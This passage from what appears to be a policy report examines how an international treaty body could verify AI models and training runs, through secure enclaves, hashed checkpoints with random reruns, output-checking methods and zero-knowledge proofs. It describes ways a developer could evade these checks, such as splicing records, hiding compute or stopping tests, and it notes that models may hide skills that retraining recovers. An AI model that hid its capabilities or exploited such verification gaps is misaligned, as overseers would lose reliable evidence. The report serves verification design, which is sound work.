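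### What enclave tests can show

Enclaves are most useful for showing that the model under test is the one in use. If the developer also serves customers from enclaves, the treaty body can compare the signed hashes from the test and the deployed service. Schnabl and colleagues also give each user a signed confirmation that the model answering them is the one that passed the audit. Compressing a model changes its hash, so in their design an enclave does the compression and signs a statement linking the two versions.

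To cover a whole service this way, a developer would need suitable chips everywhere it runs the model. Baker and colleagues note that states may have to replace insecure chips. A military system with no outside users would be harder to check, because the treaty body could not query it and ask for a signed reply.

An enclave test can show convincingly that a model has a forbidden capability. If the model completes the forbidden task and both sides accept the attestation, the host state can dispute little except whether the task was fair. The auditing experiments showed that a negative result from fixed questions is much weaker evidence, so the approved program should include retraining.

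Remote enclave testing contributes little to the findings on training limits and undeclared models. Stopping an enclave makes its contents unreadable, but this does not show that the model has been destroyed, because the developer still has the original weights.

### Where to put the enclave

Because physical access can defeat the hardware, the location decides which side bears most of the risk.

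| Location of the enclave | Who could attack the hardware | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's site | The developer and the host state | The test questions and the ability to forge results |
| Neutral country | The neutral state, or anyone it lets in | The weights, the questions and the ability to forge results |
| Treaty body's premises | The body's staff and the country where it is based | The weights and the ability to forge results |

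The weights are safest in an enclave at the developer's site, because they stay where they already are. But the treaty body's evidence is least secure there, because the party that starts the enclave can also switch it off. A developer could stop a test that was going badly, although everyone would notice.

The treaty body would be in a stronger position if it supplied the machine and had two inspectors watch it during the test. The host would want to keep or destroy the machine afterwards, as with the boxes designed to measure plutonium. Two people guarding a locked cabinet for a few days would learn far less about the developer than a team with staff passes, so the host might accept inspectors from a rival state. Of the three locations, this looks like the most realistic starting point.

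If the machine is in a neutral country, neither rival has it to itself. But the encrypted weights have to leave the developer's premises, and both sides must trust the neutral government to resist pressure and bribery. Guards from both sides would help. For retraining and internal access, Scher and Thiergart prefer a data center that both sides trust, because it would give inspectors more freedom than a narrow list of approved programs. They add that inspectors there could still struggle to confirm that they had the right model.

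Putting the enclave at the treaty body's premises gives the body the most control over its tests and the most reason to trust the results. It also puts the encrypted weights in the body's possession. The body doesn't have full custody as long as the developer releases the key only to an approved enclave for an approved test, because the body can't use the weights otherwise. This limit depends entirely on the hardware. If a staff member defeated the enclave during a test, the body would have a usable copy of the model, and the developer might never find out.

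## Verification by attestation alone

If a treaty body and a developer can't agree on where to test a model, the body could settle for attestation alone, accepting evidence of what the developer ran and forgoing any outside test of the model. Attestation suits a limit on training better than a ban on certain model behaviours, because a training run leaves records that someone can check afterwards.

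*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the basic design. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of each training run. Inspectors would then check whether the snapshots from a random sample of chips came from declared runs. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

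### Following one training run

Baker and colleagues developed the idea further, as did *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft. A check based on these designs would go roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer gives the treaty body hashes of the code, the training data and the random starting weights.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals and deposits a hash of each. The files themselves stay on its premises.
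3. Network taps, which are devices attached to the cables between servers, hash the passing traffic. This gives the treaty body a record that the developer didn't write.
4. Afterwards, the treaty body picks segments of the run at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
5. The developer takes the checkpoints, code and data for those segments to a trusted cluster, which compares them with the deposited hashes and repeats the training.
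6. The cluster reports only whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

The hashes must come before the treaty body picks segments at random. Otherwise, the developer could prepare honest records for just those segments.

In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the cluster's chips, so it can trust the results. The developer supervises the work and controls everything that leaves the building, which means searching people for storage devices and blocking radio signals, perhaps by lining a whole room with metal.

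Keeping the records can be sensitive too, especially when they include customers' conversations or classified files. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer store them encrypted in the data owner's own country, and delete them after a few days if nothing looks wrong. Large customers could keep their own logs. The treaty body could also use a list of hashes to choose which records the developer must keep, without seeing the records themselves. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs around 0.01 per cent as much as processing it. A treaty would still have to treat a missing record as a failed check, because otherwise the easiest way to cheat would be to delete the evidence.

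### How many segments to check

Suppose that 1 per cent of the segments are false and the treaty body checks 300 at random. If rerunning a false segment always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

The chance of catching a false segment depends heavily on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the total number. If 0.1 per cent are false, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the treaty body would need about 3,000 checks to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

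A 5 per cent chance of escaping detection may be low enough to deter a government that wants to stay in the treaty and keep its cheating secret, but it would not deter one that no longer minds being caught. If a government cheated at the same rate in four separate runs, its chance of escaping detection every time would be 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million.

A cheating developer can also confine the falsehood to one place. Baker and colleagues describe splicing attacks, in which a developer joins the records of two real runs and presents them as one, so that only the join is false. With 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would find the join only 3 per cent of the time. The remedy is to run low-compute tests on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

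Rerunning segments is expensive because training is. Saving more checkpoints makes each segment shorter and cheaper to repeat, but takes more storage. Suppose that a checkpoint from which the trillion-weight model can resume training takes up 10 terabytes, and that storage costs $45 a terabyte. With the $170 million run from the earlier example, 300 checks would cost:

| Checkpoints saved | Storage | Share of the run repeated | Computing for the checks | Time on 1,000 chips |
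|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.45 million | 30% | $50 million | 2.9 years |
| 10,000 | $4.5 million | 3% | $5 million | 15 weeks |
| 100,000 | $45 million | 0.3% | $0.5 million | 10 days |

The middle option is the cheapest of the three, at about 6 per cent of the cost of the run. That seems affordable for a treaty that governments care about, but 15 weeks is a long time to wait for a verdict.

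### When honest reruns don't match

An honest developer can fail a rerun because of rounding. For example, a chip that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts at 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still gets 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same program can give slightly different results each time.

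Developers can make training exactly repeatable by fixing the order of arithmetic operations, but this slows it down. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips. Some ways of splitting a larger model across chips would slow training much more until someone writes better software for them. Verifiers could instead tolerate small differences between runs, but a developer could then hide some cheating within that tolerance.

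False alarms add up across checks, as detections do. If each honest segment has a 0.1 per cent chance of a spurious mismatch, 300 checks produce at least one false alarm 26 per cent of the time. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if every technical fault counted as a violation, but that a cheat could pass off violations as faults that everyone had learned to ignore. It proposes testing the system beforehand for typical errors and agreeing on steps for disclosing more information until both sides know the cause. A sensible first step would be to rerun the segment again on different hardware.

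### Computing that the records leave out

The sampling calculation assumes that the records cover all the computing. A developer could declare one run honestly, pass all 300 checks and train a second model on the same chips without recording it.

The treaty body can look for a gap between the chips' capacity and the declared work. In the earlier example, the declared run took about 83 million chip-hours. Suppose that inspectors know from electricity meters that 50,000 chips were active for 12 weeks, which is

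50,000 × 12 × 7 × 24 ≈ 101 million chip-hours.

The developer has to explain the other 18 million or so. At the same speed, they would be enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

The developer might reply that its software was inefficient. That is hard to disprove because, according to Baker and colleagues, chips may run at anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their theoretical speed, depending on the task. Inspectors would have to estimate the best speed the developer could have reached and check whether the chips' power use matches the developer's explanation. Even an error of 1 per cent on this run would leave room for 1.2 × 10²⁴ hidden operations, still above the MIRI ceiling. This kind of accounting therefore works much better for a cap near the frontier than for a very low one, unless the treaty also shuts down most large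 data centers.

Network taps help, but they can't record everything. Traffic between servers can fill a 1-terabyte drive in about 10 seconds, so the taps must keep only hashes or samples. The links between chips inside a server are faster still, and their design makes them hard to tap. Working out from the traffic which program the chips ran is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

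Because each tool has gaps, Baker and colleagues divide the job into four checks: declared work is what the developer says it is, it obeys the rules, known data centers do nothing else, and no large data centers are hidden. They then describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips sign records of their own work | Rivals may not trust the chips |
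| Network taps | Devices record traffic between chips or servers | The fastest links are hard to tap |
| Physical sensors | Power and other readings reveal how busy the chips are | Readings are imprecise and open to spoofing |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | People can lie successfully |
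| National intelligence | States look for violations with their own spies and technology | Other states may not trust the results |

Several of these layers cannot cover all four checks alone. Sensors can show that a chip was busy, but only a rerun can confirm what it was doing. The last three layers rely on people and go beyond attestation in the strict sense, but they are the easiest to start quickly. A large project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. Google, for example, listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. But as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may know enough to report a violation.

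### Checking answers from the model in use

Rerunning can also show whether customers are using the model the developer declared. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that compares each token a service produces with the prediction of a trusted copy of the model. Language models choose among likely tokens partly at random, so both sides use the same random seed, the number that fixes those choices. Sharing the seed leaves a dishonest provider little room to deviate.

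In tests, DiFR distinguished a model compressed to four bits per weight from the original within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text, with a score above 0.999 out of 1. The provider needs no extra computing, but the checker needs a working copy of the model, so a treaty body would have to run the model on a trusted cluster.

Providers can also make their answers exactly repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a service that generates tokens at full speed, recalculates them in a fixed order, and only then releases them.

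*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another method, which avoids the rerun. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers in its calculation, then reveals a few that the checker picks at random. For a 7-billion-weight model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof with an older system called zkLLM took 388 seconds. A single check may miss cheating, so the method relies on repeating it many times. Each proof also contains some of the model's weights, so a treaty body that asked for thousands of proofs would slowly collect much of the model.

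### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) explains. A developer could use one to prove that a committed model produced a particular answer without showing anyone the weights.

The checker can do much less work than the prover. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose that the developer multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and says that the answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 1, and uses them to test the answer:

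- The second matrix gives 5 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 16 and 7 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 22.
- Feeding those results into the first matrix gives 1 × 16 + 2 × 22 = 60 and 3 × 16 + 4 × 22 = 136.
- The claimed answer gives 19 × 2 + 22 × 1 = 60 and 43 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 136.

The results agree. If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would have been 137. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication takes 10¹² multiplications of individual numbers, while this test takes 3 × 10⁸. Modern proof systems apply related random tests to a whole model. They use commitments to stop the prover from changing its numbers afterwards, and zero-knowledge systems also add random masking to keep those numbers secret.

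Producing the proof still takes a lot of computation, but much less than it used to. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that responses came from that model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use. The proof takes 70 to 95 times as much work as the answer, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion weights, of which it uses about 16 billion for each token, and keeps the weights secret. However, it works on stretches of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only the token after each stretch.

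Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves a whole reply, including the random choices. On one graphics chip, it took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights, at a cost of 6.4 cents. A treaty body that wanted 300 random replies checked in this way would pay

300 × $0.064 ≈ $19.

A frontier model would cost more, but spot checks on answers are now feasible. The bigger drawback is that Sable's proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. That version's top choice of token matches the original's 86.3 per cent of the time, so the developer would have to serve the whole-number version to customers for the proof to apply. Sable also doesn't completely hide its calculations, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid both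 problems by using ordinary number formats and hiding the weights.

Proving an entire training run is much harder. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a proof would take about 500,000 times as much work as the training. For the $170 million run, the proof would cost $85 trillion. Their plan avoids most of this work by recording hashes during training and proving only randomly chosen steps. They estimate that the developer's costs would rise by roughly 2 to 10 per cent, not counting the proofs, and that a proof of concept would take about three years.

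The three-year estimate is for a simplified case that leaves out training runs spread over several data centers. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights for each token, both of which leading developers rely on heavily. The plan lists 13 open problems as well, so three years looks optimistic for a system that could check a frontier developer.

### What exists so far

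Nobody appears to have demonstrated the whole chain, from deposited hashes to random reruns, on a frontier training run. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm is also working on power analysis and on ways to show that a computer's memory is empty.

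*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets the goal of adding the equipment to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors. The plan is to start with reruns in a sealed room and switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become good enough. That order seems right, since engineers already know how to build the equipment for reruns. As with enclaves, the hard part is securing the equipment against a determined government.

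### Which findings attestation can support

Attestation works well for establishing a model's identity. Hashes can link a finished model to its declared training run, and checks on its answers can link it to the model that customers use. Attestation can also show convincingly that a declared run stayed within a limit, if the chips are accounted for well enough.

Attestation alone gives no direct evidence of what a model can do. Training records can offer clues, and Shavit suggests checking whether the data include code for cyberattacks. But a model may gain a dangerous skill from harmless-looking data, and the treaty body would not find out unless the required attestation included a test.

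Adding such a test is becoming practical. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the main parts of a proof for a 512-token challenge took between 15.7 seconds, for a model with 0.125 billion weights, and 130.6 seconds, for one with 13 billion. Retraining, which recovered hidden skills so well in the auditing experiments, may be provable too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that needs about 250 seconds to prove one step of light retraining on a 13-billion-weight model. The 16 steps that were enough in those experiments would take

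16 × 250 = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

The developer would have to see the questions to run these tests itself, which a secure enclave avoids.

Attestation is weak at detecting undeclared models and copies, because a developer can truthfully attest to everything it did in one data center and say nothing about another. Shavit acknowledged that governments might be unable to find many of the chips sold before tracking began.

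### Proving that a copy is gone

A treaty body can check that a particular machine no longer holds a model by sending it enough random data to fill its memory, then asking for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so storing it leaves no room for anything else. If a machine with 1.5 terabytes of memory returns 1.49 terabytes correctly, it can have kept at most 10 gigabytes of its old contents, or one-hundredth of a 1-terabyte model. The body has to know the machine's full capacity and make sure the machine isn't fetching the data from another computer.

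Attestation covers only the machine tested, at the time of the test. An employee could have copied the weights onto a portable drive the day before, and the machine would still pass. To show that no copy survived, the developer would have to account for every device that could ever have received one, including any that the treaty body didn't know about. Confining the weights to monitored sites from the start would narrow the search.

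Erasure tests are more useful for the trusted cluster itself. Both sides know which machines are in the room, and the developer has watched everything that left. If every machine passes, the developer has good reason to believe the treaty body kept nothing. The developer could not be as confident about a vault the treaty body had run alone for years.

### Brief custody inside the trusted cluster

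Rerunning a segment requires a usable checkpoint, so the weights must be inside the trusted cluster during the check. For those days or weeks, the arrangement is a form of shared custody, secured by guards and walls instead of a split key.

Brief custody differs from longer custody in degree. The two would be nearly the same if the treaty body could keep encrypted checkpoints in the cluster between audits or run tests of its own choice on them. Building the cluster on the developer's premises would make the arrangement less like longer custody, since the weights would never leave the site. Zero-knowledge proofs of training would remove the need for even brief custody, if anyone can make them work at this scale.

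Developers will worry most about the end of a training run, because the last few checkpoints are nearly as valuable as the finished model. They may ask the treaty body to rerun only earlier segments. The body would have to refuse, because a developer that knew the final segments would not be rerun could train however it liked during them.
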